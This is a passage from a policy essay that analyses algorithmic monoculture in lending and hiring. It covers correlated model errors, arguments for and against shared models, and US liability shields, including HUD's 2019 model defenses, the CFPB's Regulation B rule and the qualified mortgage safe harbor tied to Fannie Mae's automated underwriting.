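*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. By the formula above, averaging the three models' forecasts would be worth only about 1.2 independent forecasters.

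That probably overstates how much the models' flaws overlap. Spiro subtracts the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, from each forecast, so a surprising event pushes everyone's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters on the same platform, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

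Models that share components, such as training data, do not always fail on the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues trained models on credit and census records, giving them either the same data or separate samples from the same source. Sharing data generally concentrated the errors on the same individuals but barely changed the error rates, so a certifier that checked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

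The researchers expected shared foundation models to have a similar effect, but the results were mixed. When the task was to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch on those photographs concentrated errors more than models adapted from a common foundation model did. The researchers suspect that the foundation model's broader training kept the adapted models from picking up the quirks of the celebrity dataset. In the language tasks, the adaptation method that changed the foundation model least concentrated errors the most.

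It is therefore hard to tell how independent a group of models is by counting developers or listing components. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that reliance on a few general-purpose models creates single points of failure across healthcare, finance, education and other fields, and that even separately developed models may share weaknesses. The report synthesizes existing research and does not estimate how often such failures will happen.

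### The case for sharing

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. They respond to the worry about exclusion mainly by arguing that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the firms' choice of algorithms may change who ends up without a job, but not how many people do. The runner-up at one firm becomes the top remaining candidate at the next.

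This is a serious objection to the example with five lenders, which assumes that each refuses everyone below a fixed score. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm excludes more people when cutoffs stay fixed. They think lending is closer to hiring, because lenders have a certain amount of money to lend and a borrower can take on only so much debt. That may be true of a small bank with a fixed budget, but it is less convincing for a lender that can raise more money when it finds more good borrowers.

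They also doubt that sharing makes the exclusion of a whole social group more likely. Suppose 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. A shared algorithm leaves a group jobless only if it ranks every member in the bottom ten. With separate algorithms, a group can end up jobless even if some firms rank its members higher, because a candidate whom every firm ranks second can still go unhired. Which system is riskier depends on how biased the available algorithms are. A single algorithm may also make bias easier to find and remove, since its rankings directly determine the outcome.

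Separate algorithms also don't necessarily spread rejections across different people over time. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each hires its top choice, so B is rejected. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is rejected again.

Another objection is that a shared algorithm gives people less control over their prospects. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms reward those who are able to apply many times. The simulations by Kim and colleagues support this. When firms ranked applicants randomly and independently, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one. When all firms used the same language model, they were only about twice as likely. Successful applicants also got jobs they liked better under the shared model, because the firms all wanted the same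 people, who could then choose among them.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that several independent algorithms can choose better candidates than one algorithm of similar quality. But they point out that real algorithms' errors are already correlated, which reduces the advantage of using several, and that a vendor could combine many algorithms into one. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a combined algorithm used by every firm did best, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. They acknowledge that the combined algorithm may be impractical to build, since someone must still pay for all the separate information it uses.

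They also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the common algorithm overlooks. They cite a result that when firms choose freely among ranking methods, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach. A safe harbor for the standard model would weaken this effect of competition because it gives firms an incentive to stop looking for independent information. The result about free choice does not account for such an incentive.

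The objection the paper treats as most compelling concerns learning. If a shared algorithm undervalues a type of candidate early on, nobody hires such people, so nobody discovers the mistake. Separate algorithms give them more chances to be hired. Lending has the same problem, since a lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. Platforms that deliberately try uncertain options can reduce this problem, and a combined algorithm also helped in the hiring simulations. The paper does not analyze what happens when a model suddenly fails for all its users at once, so it largely leaves out the danger of simultaneous losses.

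Sharing a model also has practical advantages. Lenders can split the cost of testing, one repair can reach all of them, and a regulator can audit one model instead of 100. Rare errors also come to light sooner if someone collects complaints from all the lenders. If an error affects one applicant in 10,000, a lender with 1,000 applicants a year would see it about once a decade, while 100 such lenders together would see about ten cases a year. Bengio and colleagues caution that repairs after deployment can disrupt the organizations that depend on a model, and that regulators struggle to follow all its uses.

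Suppose better testing cuts the shared model's yearly chance of failure from 1% to 0.2%. The 100 lenders would then average 0.2 failures a year in total, compared with one if they used separate models. Sharing would be the better choice unless a failure that hit every lender did more than five times as much harm per lender as an isolated one. That could happen if rejected applicants had no other lender to try or if the developer ran out of money to compensate them.

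### Several models from one dataset

Lenders might be able to keep some of the benefits of sharing a model without all misjudging the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) investigates mathematically whether a developer with only one dataset can produce several accurate models that seldom all make a mistake about the same person.

The answer depends on where the mistake comes from. Training usually involves random choices controlled by a number called a seed. If a mistake about an applicant depends on the seed, the developer can retrain with new seeds and give each lender a different version. The paper proves that this works for "replicable" algorithms, which almost always produce the same model from different samples of data if the seed stays the same. Because the sample hardly affects the result, the variation must come mainly from the seed, so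 each new seed gives the applicant a nearly independent chance. In the ideal case, five versions that each have a 20% chance of wrongly refusing her would all do so only 0.032% of the time, as with five independent lenders.

New seeds don't help if the data contain no evidence about people like her. Suppose she belongs to a group that makes up one in 1,000 borrowers. A sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including nobody from the group, and every model trained on it may then refuse her. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data.

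The method would also do little for the applicant whose records were confused with a stranger's, if the error came from a credit file that every version used. A safe-harbor certificate that covers one exact model also discourages the developer from supplying different versions, unless the certifier is willing to approve the training method or test each version.

### How much a shield adds

Markets can concentrate without a safe harbor, so it would be a mistake to blame one for all the concentration that follows it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributes the small number of leading general-purpose models mainly to the cost of entry, which can reach hundreds of millions of dollars for one model. Hiring software shows a similar pattern. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues cite a 2021 figure that over 30% of the Fortune 100 used one vendor, HireVue. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues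 put the share at over 60% by May 2023.

The example with two firms shows why the added effect of a liability shield can range from none to large. If the vendor's model puts the strong candidate first 80% of the time, both firms buy it even without protection from lawsuits, so a shield changes nothing. If the model does so only 55% of the time, one firm buys it, the other keeps its own reviewer, and both miss the strong candidate 7.5% of the time. A shield for users of the model will then make the second firm switch if the protection is worth more than about 2% of the value of a strong hire. Once it switches, the chance that both firms miss the strong candidate doubles to 15%.

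Removing the shield would not fully correct the firms' incentives either, because no single deployer bears the full cost of the systemic risk it adds. If one lender's model fails, its applicants can try another lender, but not if every lender's model fails. Suppose the harm at each failing lender is $10,000 multiplied by the number of lenders that fail together. If 100 lenders share a model and it fails, the total harm is $100 million. If one of them had used an unrelated model, the total would have been about $98 million. That lender's choice therefore added almost $2 million in harm, of which only $1 million fell on its own applicants. The lender would pay for about half of the harm it added under full liability and none of it under full immunity.

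Lawmakers could weaken the incentive to use the same model by protecting any model that meets a standard, whether or not it is popular. This would help only if the protected models failed on different people. A certifier could check this by running all of them on the same cases and counting the errors they share. Kim and colleagues point out that much of this data already exists for language models, because benchmarks test many models on the same questions.

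## The 2019 United States proposal to shield housing and lending algorithms

The clearest attempt to protect deployers for using a standard model came from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act. The Act bans discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes on grounds such as race, religion, sex, disability and national origin. In an August proposal, HUD (2019) offered lenders and landlords three ways to defend a model whose results were worse for a group protected by the Act. It dropped all three a year later, before they had taken effect, so there is no evidence of how lenders would have behaved under them. But the wording was specific enough to work out who would have had to check the model under each defense, and under one of them nobody would have had to.

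### The claim the defenses would have blocked

Disparate impact is discrimination shown by a policy's unequal effects on a protected group, without proof of intent. It is often the only practical claim for challenging the use of a model, because the model's developer may never have thought about race.

Under HUD's 2013 rule, a disparate-impact case has three steps. The plaintiff must first prove that a practice causes a discriminatory effect, or predictably will. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest.

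In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a dispute over tax credits for low-income housing, the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but it limited them. Besides showing a statistical gap, the plaintiff must identify a policy and show "robust causality" between it and the gap. The Court said the law targets "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary" barriers and warned that a looser standard could push companies toward racial quotas.

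HUD concluded that it should rewrite the 2013 test to fit this decision. Some commenters had already told the department that this was unnecessary, because the Court had mentioned the 2013 rule without asking for changes and lower courts had since relied on the rule and the decision together.

Suppose a mortgage lender buys a score from a vendor and refuses everyone below the vendor's recommended cutoff, which excludes 40% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants. A rejected Black applicant sues. Her expert shows that a version of the score that counts rent payments would predict default equally well, cost the same and exclude only 28% of Black applicants. Under the 2013 test she has a strong case. Even if the lender proves that it needs a score, she can win at the third step by showing that the less discriminatory version would work as well.

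### One lender and three defenses

The 2019 proposal would have made her case harder by requiring her to allege facts at the outset supporting five elements, including that the score was arbitrary, artificial and unnecessary, and had a robust causal link to the disparity. If she got past that stage, the lender could still have won by proving any one of the three model defenses.

The inputs defense required the lender to list the material factors in the score and show that none relied in any material part on substitutes or close proxies for a protected class. The lender also had to show that the score predicted credit risk or served a similar valid objective. For example, if the factors were debts, missed payments and length of credit history, the lender would go through each and argue that it was not a close proxy for race. HUD explained that the applicant could respond by showing that a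 factor was correlated with a protected class. The proposed text set a higher bar for the applicant, since many factors are correlated with race without being close proxies for it.

Examining factors one at a time can also miss a proxy formed by several factors together. Suppose a model uses 25 yes-or-no factors. Each is true of 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size, and within each group the factors are independent. Guessing a person's group from any one factor is correct 60% of the time, so no single factor is a close proxy. Guessing from the majority of all 25 is correct about 85% of the time.

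To use the industry-standard defense, the lender had to show that a recognized third party "that determines industry standards" produced, maintained or distributed the model, that the lender had not chosen the inputs or methods itself, and that it was using the model as the third party intended. It didn't have to show anything about the factors. The applicant could answer that the lender's own use or misuse of the model caused the disparity. She might win if the lender had applied a credit-card score to mortgages, and perhaps if it had set a higher cutoff than the vendor recommended. Because this lender followed the vendor's instructions, it would win even if she proved that the score predicted default badly and that one of its inputs was a stand-in for race.

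The validation defense required an "objective and unbiased neutral third party" to have reviewed the model and found that it was statistically sound, predicted accurately and did not rely on close proxies. The applicant could argue that the reviewer was not neutral or that the review was incomplete, but the proposal did not specify whether a reviewer paid by the vendor counted as neutral, how recent the review had to be, or whether it had to cover borrowers similar to the lender's own. A single national study commissioned by the vendor might therefore have protected all the vendor's customers for years.

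| Defense | What the lender had to prove | How the applicant could answer | Who else she might sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | No close proxies, and a predictive score | An input is a close proxy, or the score doesn't predict | The vendor, which could make the same argument about the inputs |
| Industry standard | A recognized outside source, and use as intended | The lender changed or misused the score | The vendor, if the Act reaches it |
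| Validation | A favorable review by a neutral expert | The reviewer was biased, or the review was inadequate | The vendor, which could point to the same review |

Pointing to the version of the score that includes rent payments would not directly defeat any of the three defenses. A score can be predictive, validated and free of close proxies even when an equally accurate version would refuse far fewer Black applicants. The third step of the 2013 test covers this situation, but a lender that proved a model defense could avoid that step.

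### Whether the vendor is the right defendant

Commenters had asked for a safe harbor for the increasingly common models that assess creditworthiness. HUD responded that such models can be invaluable for extending credit to underserved people. For standard models, it added that a lender may not have access to the factors in a vendor's model, and so may be unable to defend even a perfectly rational one. It also argued that a successful suit against the developer removes the problem from the whole industry, while one against a lender only removes the model from that lender.

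The argument about access has some force, but a lender can learn a lot without seeing inside a model. It knows whom it refused and which of its borrowers repaid, and it can ask the vendor for test results before signing a contract. The applicant knows much less, so the lack of access that might excuse a lender from defending the model also weighs against leaving the applicant to investigate the vendor alone.

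The proposal might also have left deployers knowing less about their models' effects. It stated that HUD's fair housing rules do not require or encourage anyone to collect data on race and other protected traits, and that a court should not hold the lack of such data against a party. Other laws require many mortgage lenders to collect this data. But a landlord who used a standard tenant-screening score and kept no such records would have had little way to notice a disparity and no legal reason to look for one.

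The argument about the proper defendant is stronger. If 300 lenders use the score, one suit against the vendor could do more than many suits against lenders. But the applicant could sue both if the law allowed it, so this supports holding the vendor liable rather than excusing the lender. A lender that might have to pay damages also has a reason to ask for the version of the score that includes rent payments, which gives the vendor a reason to offer it.

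A suit against the vendor might also fail. The lending section of the Fair Housing Act applies to businesses that engage in residential real estate transactions, and a company that only sells scores can argue that it does not. Another section, which is not limited to such businesses, forbids making a dwelling unavailable because of race. But the vendor could reply that the lender chose to use the score and refused the loan. The 2019 proposal required a direct link between the disparity and the applicant's injury, which would have helped this argument. The lender and the vendor could each have blamed the other, and the applicant might have recovered nothing from either.

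HUD denied that it was creating a special exemption for algorithms. It said a successful defense would show that the lender's use of the model had not caused the disparity. That reasonably describes a case in which the model's inputs turn out not to be responsible for the disparity, but it fits the industry-standard defense poorly, because a lender using a given score would reject the same applicants no matter who designed it.

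HUD compared this defense to one for defendants whose choices are limited by law. But a lender that uses a model because its competitors do could usually have chosen another. The comparison works best for mortgage underwriting software that lenders need to sell their loans.

Some commenters also argued that HUD lacked the power to create safe harbors from the Fair Housing Act because only Congress can do so. In 2016 HUD had refused to give insurers a safe harbor, partly because it thought it "practically impossible" to define the protected practices precisely enough to avoid disputes in individual cases.

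### Adoption and validity

Opponents of the defenses included the technology and civil rights nonprofit Upturn, the research group AI Now Institute, and several state attorneys general. The main objection was that "industry standard" describes how widely a model is used, not whether it works.

A supporter of the defense could reply that lenders lose money on bad loans, so they would not all use a score that failed to predict default. This is partly right, because if 200 lenders each tested a score on their own borrowers before buying it, its popularity would be good evidence that it predicts default. But if five lenders tested it and 195 copied them, its popularity would be only about as informative as five tests. A shield for standard models encourages copying by protecting lenders whether or not they have run a test, so it makes popularity less informative just as the law starts to rely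 on it.

Lenders' adoption of a score is weak evidence about its disparate impact, even if they chose it carefully. A lender has a financial reason to find out whether a score predicts default, but much less reason to find out whether an equally accurate score would refuse fewer Black applicants, since it may earn about the same from either one. Two hundred lenders could all have tested the score honestly without any of them checking for such an alternative, which is the question at issue in the applicant's lawsuit. The applicant may also be judged by the same score at the next lender she tries.

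The defense also required that the third party determine industry standards, but did not clearly require that the model itself be an industry standard. The first lender to use a completely new score from a recognized vendor would apparently have qualified for protection. However, HUD described the defense as covering a model that "is standard in the industry", so a court might have read that requirement into the text.

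### Rules that leave validation with the user

Four federal agencies had already rejected this sort of evidence for employment tests in 1978, when they adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, an employer whose hiring test screened out a protected group at a much higher rate needed evidence that the test was valid for the job. The employer could not substitute the general reputation of the test or its publisher, promotional material, testimonials from sellers and users, or data on how often others used the test. It could rely on a validity study done elsewhere only if the jobs were closely similar and other conditions were met.

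The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending generally, takes a similar approach to credit scores that consider age. Age is a protected trait under the Act, but a lender may use it in an "empirically derived" scoring system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound". Regulation B, which implements the Act, defines these terms. The system's purpose must be to evaluate creditworthiness, and it must be based on data about creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period. Its developer must have validated it by accepted statistical methods, and it must be revalidated periodically and adjusted when its predictions get worse.

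A lender can buy such a system from a vendor. If the lender could not validate the system on its own borrowers during development, it must do so once it has enough experience with them. A system that fails this validation loses its special status for that lender, even if it works well for other lenders.

HUD's validation defense used the Act's terms but left out Regulation B's requirements to revalidate and to test on the lender's own borrowers. Those requirements make Regulation B similar to the immunity conditional on monitoring in the earlier example of models S and A. Regulation B's test also never protected lenders from disparate-impact claims. Its official commentary had long stated that neutral factors in a qualifying score could still be challenged because of their effects.

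In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to validate their own use of vendors' models, even if the vendor kept the code secret. In that case, a bank could rely more on testing how changes in the inputs affected the results and on comparing the model with alternatives. The agencies also told banks to compare a model's predictions with their own outcomes and to plan in case the vendor stopped supporting the model. Bank examiners could criticize a bank that ignored this advice, but the guidance gave rejected applicants no right to sue. It also did not apply to the independent mortgage companies that HUD's defenses would have covered.

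All three rules assume that a user can test a model it did not build. This weakens the case for fully excusing lenders, although testing is expensive and a small lender may have too few defaults to learn much from its own records. Small lenders could pool their data, or a neutral reviewer could test the score on borrowers like theirs. HUD's validation defense could have required either one.

### The replacement of 2020

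The proposal drew 45,758 comments. HUD (2020) dropped the three defenses in its final rule of September 2020 because it concluded that they would probably have been "unnecessarily broad in their effect". It added that it was too early to regulate algorithms more directly, because the law on them was still developing.

The final rule contained a narrower defense for practices that predict an outcome. A lender could show that its model assessed risk accurately or was not overly restrictive toward the protected group. HUD reasoned that if a lender held Black applicants to an unnecessarily strict standard, those it approved would default less often than its other borrowers, so the standard could not have been too strict if they defaulted at least as often.

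This defense depended on the lender's results rather than the vendor's standing, so a lender needed some knowledge of how its loans had performed. HUD described the defense as a supplement to the step at which a defendant shows a valid interest. After that step, the plaintiff can propose a less discriminatory alternative, which could be the version of the score with rent payments.

Comparing default rates can nevertheless mislead. Suppose a lender approves white applicants whose risk of default is up to 10%. Half of those it approves have a 2% risk and half have a 10% risk, so their average default rate is 6%. The lender refuses Black applicants whose risk is above 8%, and nearly all of those it approves have a risk of 8%. Black borrowers then default more often than white borrowers, at about 8% compared with 6%, so the lender does not appear to have been too strict with them. Yet it refuses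 Black applicants with a 9% risk while approving white applicants with a 10% risk. A court that accepted overall averages would miss this discrimination. HUD's explanation referred to "similarly situated" borrowers, however, and a court could avoid the mistake by insisting on comparing people of similar risk.

The replacement never took effect either. A federal court in Massachusetts put it on hold on October 25, 2020, the day before it was due to take effect. HUD restored the 2013 test in March 2023.

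### Whether a shield still matters

Since 2025 the federal government has moved from limiting disparate-impact liability to trying to end it. An April 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate such liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, HUD announced in September that it would prioritize claims of intentional discrimination. In December, HUD told a federal appeals court hearing a challenge to its disparate-impact rule that it intended to reconsider the rule (Consumer Finance Monitor, *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule*, 2026).

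HUD (2026) then proposed in January to delete its disparate-impact regulations and leave disparate-impact questions to the courts. It appears not to have finalized the proposal by early December 2026. Deleting the regulations would not end disparate-impact liability, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities* based that liability on the Fair Housing Act itself. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) therefore advises housing providers to keep assessing their policies for discriminatory effects.

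The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B for most lenders, has gone further. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April and effective from July 21, states that ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims. The bureau mainly argues that the Act lacks effects language comparable to the Fair Housing Act's ban on making a dwelling "otherwise" unavailable. Opponents cited instructions to courts in congressional reports from the 1970s to consider the effects of a lender's practices, as well as decades of consistent interpretation by regulators. The bureau acknowledges that two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA allows such claims, but says that neither analyzed the Act's text.

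The same rule deleted the commentary's warning about neutral factors in credit scores. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A lender that deliberately adopts a neutral-looking factor as a proxy for race can still be liable for intentional discrimination, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* points out.

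The change faces at least two lawsuits. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed one of them on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). States are also resisting, and in September fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections in housing and lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

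If the courts accept the bureau's reading, a federal shield against disparate-impact claims would therefore add little for car loans or credit cards, because there would be no federal claim to block. Withdrawing the liability removes a lender's legal reason to look for disparities, much as full immunity would, but it should have less effect on the choice of model, because a lender would not give up any protection by using an unusual one. In the earlier example, full immunity for S alone made A $18,000 a year more expensive for the lender than S. If the lender were liable for neither model, the difference would be only the $3,000 in price.

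A shield could still be valuable for mortgages and rentals, because claims under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws remain. But HUD probably could not provide a reliable one without an act of Congress. HUD notes that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. A future administration could revive the 2019 defenses and decline to bring cases against lenders that met them, but judges might not apply those defenses when rejected applicants sued. Even an act of Congress would leave state claims in place unless it displaced them too.

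Lenders still seem to want such protection. Some commenters who supported the CFPB's rule also asked the bureau for safe harbors. An anonymous commenter predicted that the rule would hardly change how banks organize their fair lending programs, since states and private plaintiffs could still bring disparate-impact claims. If that prediction is right, those banks keep checking their models because of the remaining liability, which a broad shield would remove.

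## The qualified mortgage rule and automated underwriting

HUD's defenses never took effect, but another safe harbor for mortgage lenders has been in force since January 2014, and researchers have measured some of its effects. It limits liability under a duty that Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Before making a home loan, a lender must use verified information to reach a reasonable, good-faith conclusion that the borrower can repay it. The lender must consider eight factors, including income, existing debts and credit history, but may weigh them with its own method or model.

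According to the CFPB's *Ability-to-Repay and Qualified Mortgage Rule Assessment Report* (2019), a borrower can sue within three years of an ability-to-repay violation and recover actual losses, legal costs and up to three years of interest and fees. If the lender or a later owner of the loan forecloses, the borrower can use the violation to reduce the debt, however many years have passed.

### How software approval became legal protection

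The rule protects lenders that make "qualified mortgages". Such a loan generally cannot last more than 30 years, charge fees above 3% of its amount, or put off repayment through interest-only periods or a large final payment. The lender has a conclusive safe harbor if the annual rate on a first mortgage is less than 1.5 percentage points above the average rate offered to low-risk borrowers. The borrower's ability-to-repay claim fails once the lender shows that the loan qualified, even if the lender should have known that the borrower could not afford it. At higher rates the lender gets only a rebuttable presumption, and the borrower can still win by proving that it was unreasonable for the lender to conclude that the borrower could repay. The rule does not block other claims, such as discrimination.

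Lenders have had several ways to qualify a loan. All of them limit loan features and fees, and each adds its own test.

| Route to protection | Additional test | Who controls the test |
|---|---|---|
| General category, original version | Monthly debts of no more than 43% of income | The CFPB |
| Temporary category | Eligible for purchase by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac | The two companies |
| Small lenders | The lender keeps the loan for three years | The CFPB |
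| General category, revised version | Annual rate less than 2.25 points above the benchmark | The CFPB sets the limit, but lenders set the rates |

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the federal government has controlled since 2008, buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee the securities made from them. They judge most loans with automated underwriting software, called Desktop Underwriter at Fannie Mae and Loan Product Advisor (formerly Loan Prospector) at Freddie Mac. A lender enters an application's details and learns whether the company would buy the loan. Because the temporary category required only that a loan be eligible for purchase, a lender could get the software's approval, keep the loan and still have the safe harbor. Lenders could therefore meet a legal duty to borrowers by using a model that the companies had built to choose their own purchases.

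This gave software updates legal consequences. In July 2017, Fannie Mae released a version of Desktop Underwriter that dropped some extra conditions for borrowers whose debt payments took more than 45% of their income. Loans to these borrowers rose from 6% of Fannie Mae's purchases in June to 19% in December, and in March 2018 Fannie Mae tightened the criteria again. Both updates changed the range of protected loans for every lender that used the software, without any amendment to the regulation.

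Elsewhere in the rule, the CFPB had rejected a similar idea, a draft provision that would have let lenders look to "widely accepted" underwriting standards when deciding whether a borrower could repay. The bureau thought it might distract lenders from making their own reasonable judgments, slow their response to changing conditions and discourage innovation. The temporary category seems to have had some of these drawbacks. For example, Fannie Mae began to let lenders verify income, assets and employment with a single report from an approved vendor. The CFPB noted that other companies would struggle to use such methods on their own because the technical details were confidential.

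Lenders still had to do some checking after Desktop Underwriter approved a loan. Under Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, approval brings a limited waiver of the promises a lender otherwise makes about a loan's quality. A lender that finds contradictory information must investigate it or set the recommendation aside, and can lose the waiver. The software flags possible inconsistencies, but Fannie Mae holds the lender responsible for accurate information whether or not a warning appears. These terms resemble the immunity conditional on monitoring in the example of models S and A, except that the lender has to check its data rather than the model. A lender could therefore comply fully without learning whether Desktop Underwriter had misjudged that lender's borrowers.

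### What the regulator found

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's share of home-purchase loans of up to $417,000 without government insurance rose from 69% in 2013 to 71% in 2017, although the CFPB had expected the two companies to lose market share as private lending recovered. Their share of refinancing loans fell from 83% to 76%. The safe harbor may therefore have helped keep the market concentrated, but it did not cause a large shift to the two companies.

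Lenders had other reasons to stay with them. The companies were ready buyers, and each had more than 100 pages of instructions for calculating income and debt. The CFPB's instructions were 11 pages long, and many lenders found them ambiguous.

Use of the software is better evidence of the legal protection's influence, because a lender that plans to keep a loan has less reason to check whether Fannie Mae would buy it. From 2013 to 2016, the ratio of software approvals to loans the companies bought stayed fairly stable overall. But it rose for borrowers with debts above 43% of income, who could not qualify under the general category, and perhaps slightly for the self-employed, whose income was hard to document under the CFPB's instructions. The CFPB thought that lenders might increasingly be using the software to gain legal protection for loans they did not sell. The effect looks modest, and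 other market trends may have contributed to it.

The rule had a much larger effect on the few loans that no category protected. Most of these went to borrowers whose debts exceeded 43% of income and who wanted a loan too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy. Using applications to nine large lenders, the CFPB estimated that the rule eliminated 63 to 70% of the home-purchase loans they would otherwise have approved for such borrowers between 2014 and 2016. The eliminated loans equaled only 1.5 to 2% of all these lenders' home-purchase loans.

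Approval rates in this group fell at every level of credit score and income, not just among the riskiest applicants, so the average rejected applicant had a better score and a higher income than before. The share of unprotected loans that became at least 60 days late within two years stayed at 0.6%. The CFPB concluded that lenders were probably rejecting these applicants to avoid lawsuits rather than bad loans. It estimated that the nine lenders gave up $20 million to $26 million a year in profit by doing so.

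One comparison is more favorable to liability. Among loans to similarly indebted borrowers that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac backed, the share with late payments rose from 0.6% for loans made in 2012 and 2013 to 1.0% for loans made in 2014 and 2015. Unprotected loans therefore did better relative to protected ones after the rule took effect, which is what we would expect if the threat of lawsuits kept lenders careful. But the two companies were also accepting more borrowers with high debts, and the unprotected loans were mostly much larger and went to a different sort of borrower.

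### What lenders charged for losing the shield

DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2020), in *Regulating Household Leverage*, isolated the safe harbor's effect more cleanly. They studied jumbo loans, which are too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy. From January 2014, lenders had the safe harbor for most jumbo loans to borrowers whose debt payments were up to 43% of their income, but not for loans above that limit. They compared how interest rates changed on either side of the limit. The rates had moved together before the rule, but afterwards rates above the limit were 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points higher, and the increase began exactly at 43%. On a roughly average jumbo loan of $640,000, this adds $640 to $960 in interest in the first year.

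To estimate how much lending disappeared, they worked out how many loans above 43% lenders would have made without the rule. They took the distribution of jumbo loans in 2013 and adjusted it for the changes among smaller loans, which the temporary category exempted from the 43% limit. The same method predicted the distribution well for earlier years, when the rules did not change.

In 2014, about 35% of the jumbo loans expected above the limit were missing. About 20% had moved below it because borrowers took on less debt, and the other 15% were not made at all, a loss of roughly $600 million in lending. These figures cover only fixed-rate loans. When adjustable-rate loans are included, about a third moved below the limit and 10% were not made. The CFPB's figure of 63 to 70% is higher, perhaps because it covers only nine large lenders, and borrowers they refused could try smaller ones.

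Lenders reacted strongly to a small legal risk. The CFPB had predicted that lawsuits would add the equivalent of 0.03 to 0.10 percentage points to the rate, and DeFusco and colleagues reported that nobody had yet brought one. The higher rates explain little of the decline in lending. A typical borrower just above the limit would have had to borrow about 4.4% less to get below it, while earlier research suggests that such a small rate increase reduces borrowing by less than 0.5%. More likely, many lenders stopped offering these loans.

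The lenders that withdrew tended to be those that relied on others to do the checking. Many lenders use brokers or other outside firms to collect a borrower's documents, which are the lender's main defense in an ability-to-repay suit. After the rule took effect, the share of jumbo loans that came through such firms fell by about 30 percentage points more above the limit, where lenders lacked the shield, than below it. A lender that is liable for checks it cannot observe has the same problem as the developer in the earlier example, which could not see whether its customers monitored the model.

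This is good evidence that even a modest liability risk can push lenders toward whatever the law protects. Legal protection for certain models might likewise drive users away from an unprotected model, even if its users were rarely sued. But lenders had also adopted one model's rules without any legal protection for doing so. Fannie Mae's software rejected most borrowers with debt payments above 45% of income, and in 2013 the number of jumbo loans already dropped sharply at 45%, although Fannie Mae could not buy them. Many banks used the software to screen jumbo loans or copied its rules.

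DeFusco and colleagues did not track defaults on loans made under the rule, so their study provides much less evidence on whether the shield made loans better or worse. They instead looked at jumbo loans from 2005 to 2008 and found that borrowers above the 43% limit had generally defaulted about as often as those just below it. About 24% of mortgages made in 2007 defaulted within five years, and they estimated that applying the limit to all mortgages would have lowered that rate by only about 0.2 percentage points.

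The 43% limit therefore predicted poorly which jumbo borrowers could repay. The rule's restrictions on loan features may have been more useful. The CFPB found that 50 to 60% of the loans from 2005 to 2007 that went into foreclosure within two years had features that the rule restricts. But lenders had largely stopped making such loans before the rule existed. This evidence does not show whether lenders with a safe harbor checked their borrowers less carefully.

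### From a debt limit to a price test

The temporary category was originally due to expire by January 2021. The CFPB estimated that about 957,000 loans made in 2018, or 16% of first mortgages, went to borrowers whose debts exceeded the 43% limit and qualified only because of this category. CFPB's *Qualified Mortgage Definition Under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* (2020) therefore replaced the 43% limit with a price test. A first mortgage now generally qualifies if its annual rate is less than 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark, and the conclusive safe harbor still applies only below 1.5 points. Lenders must also consider and verify the borrower's income and debts. Lenders could use the new test from March 2021, and the bureau later postponed the mandatory date from July 2021 to October 2022.

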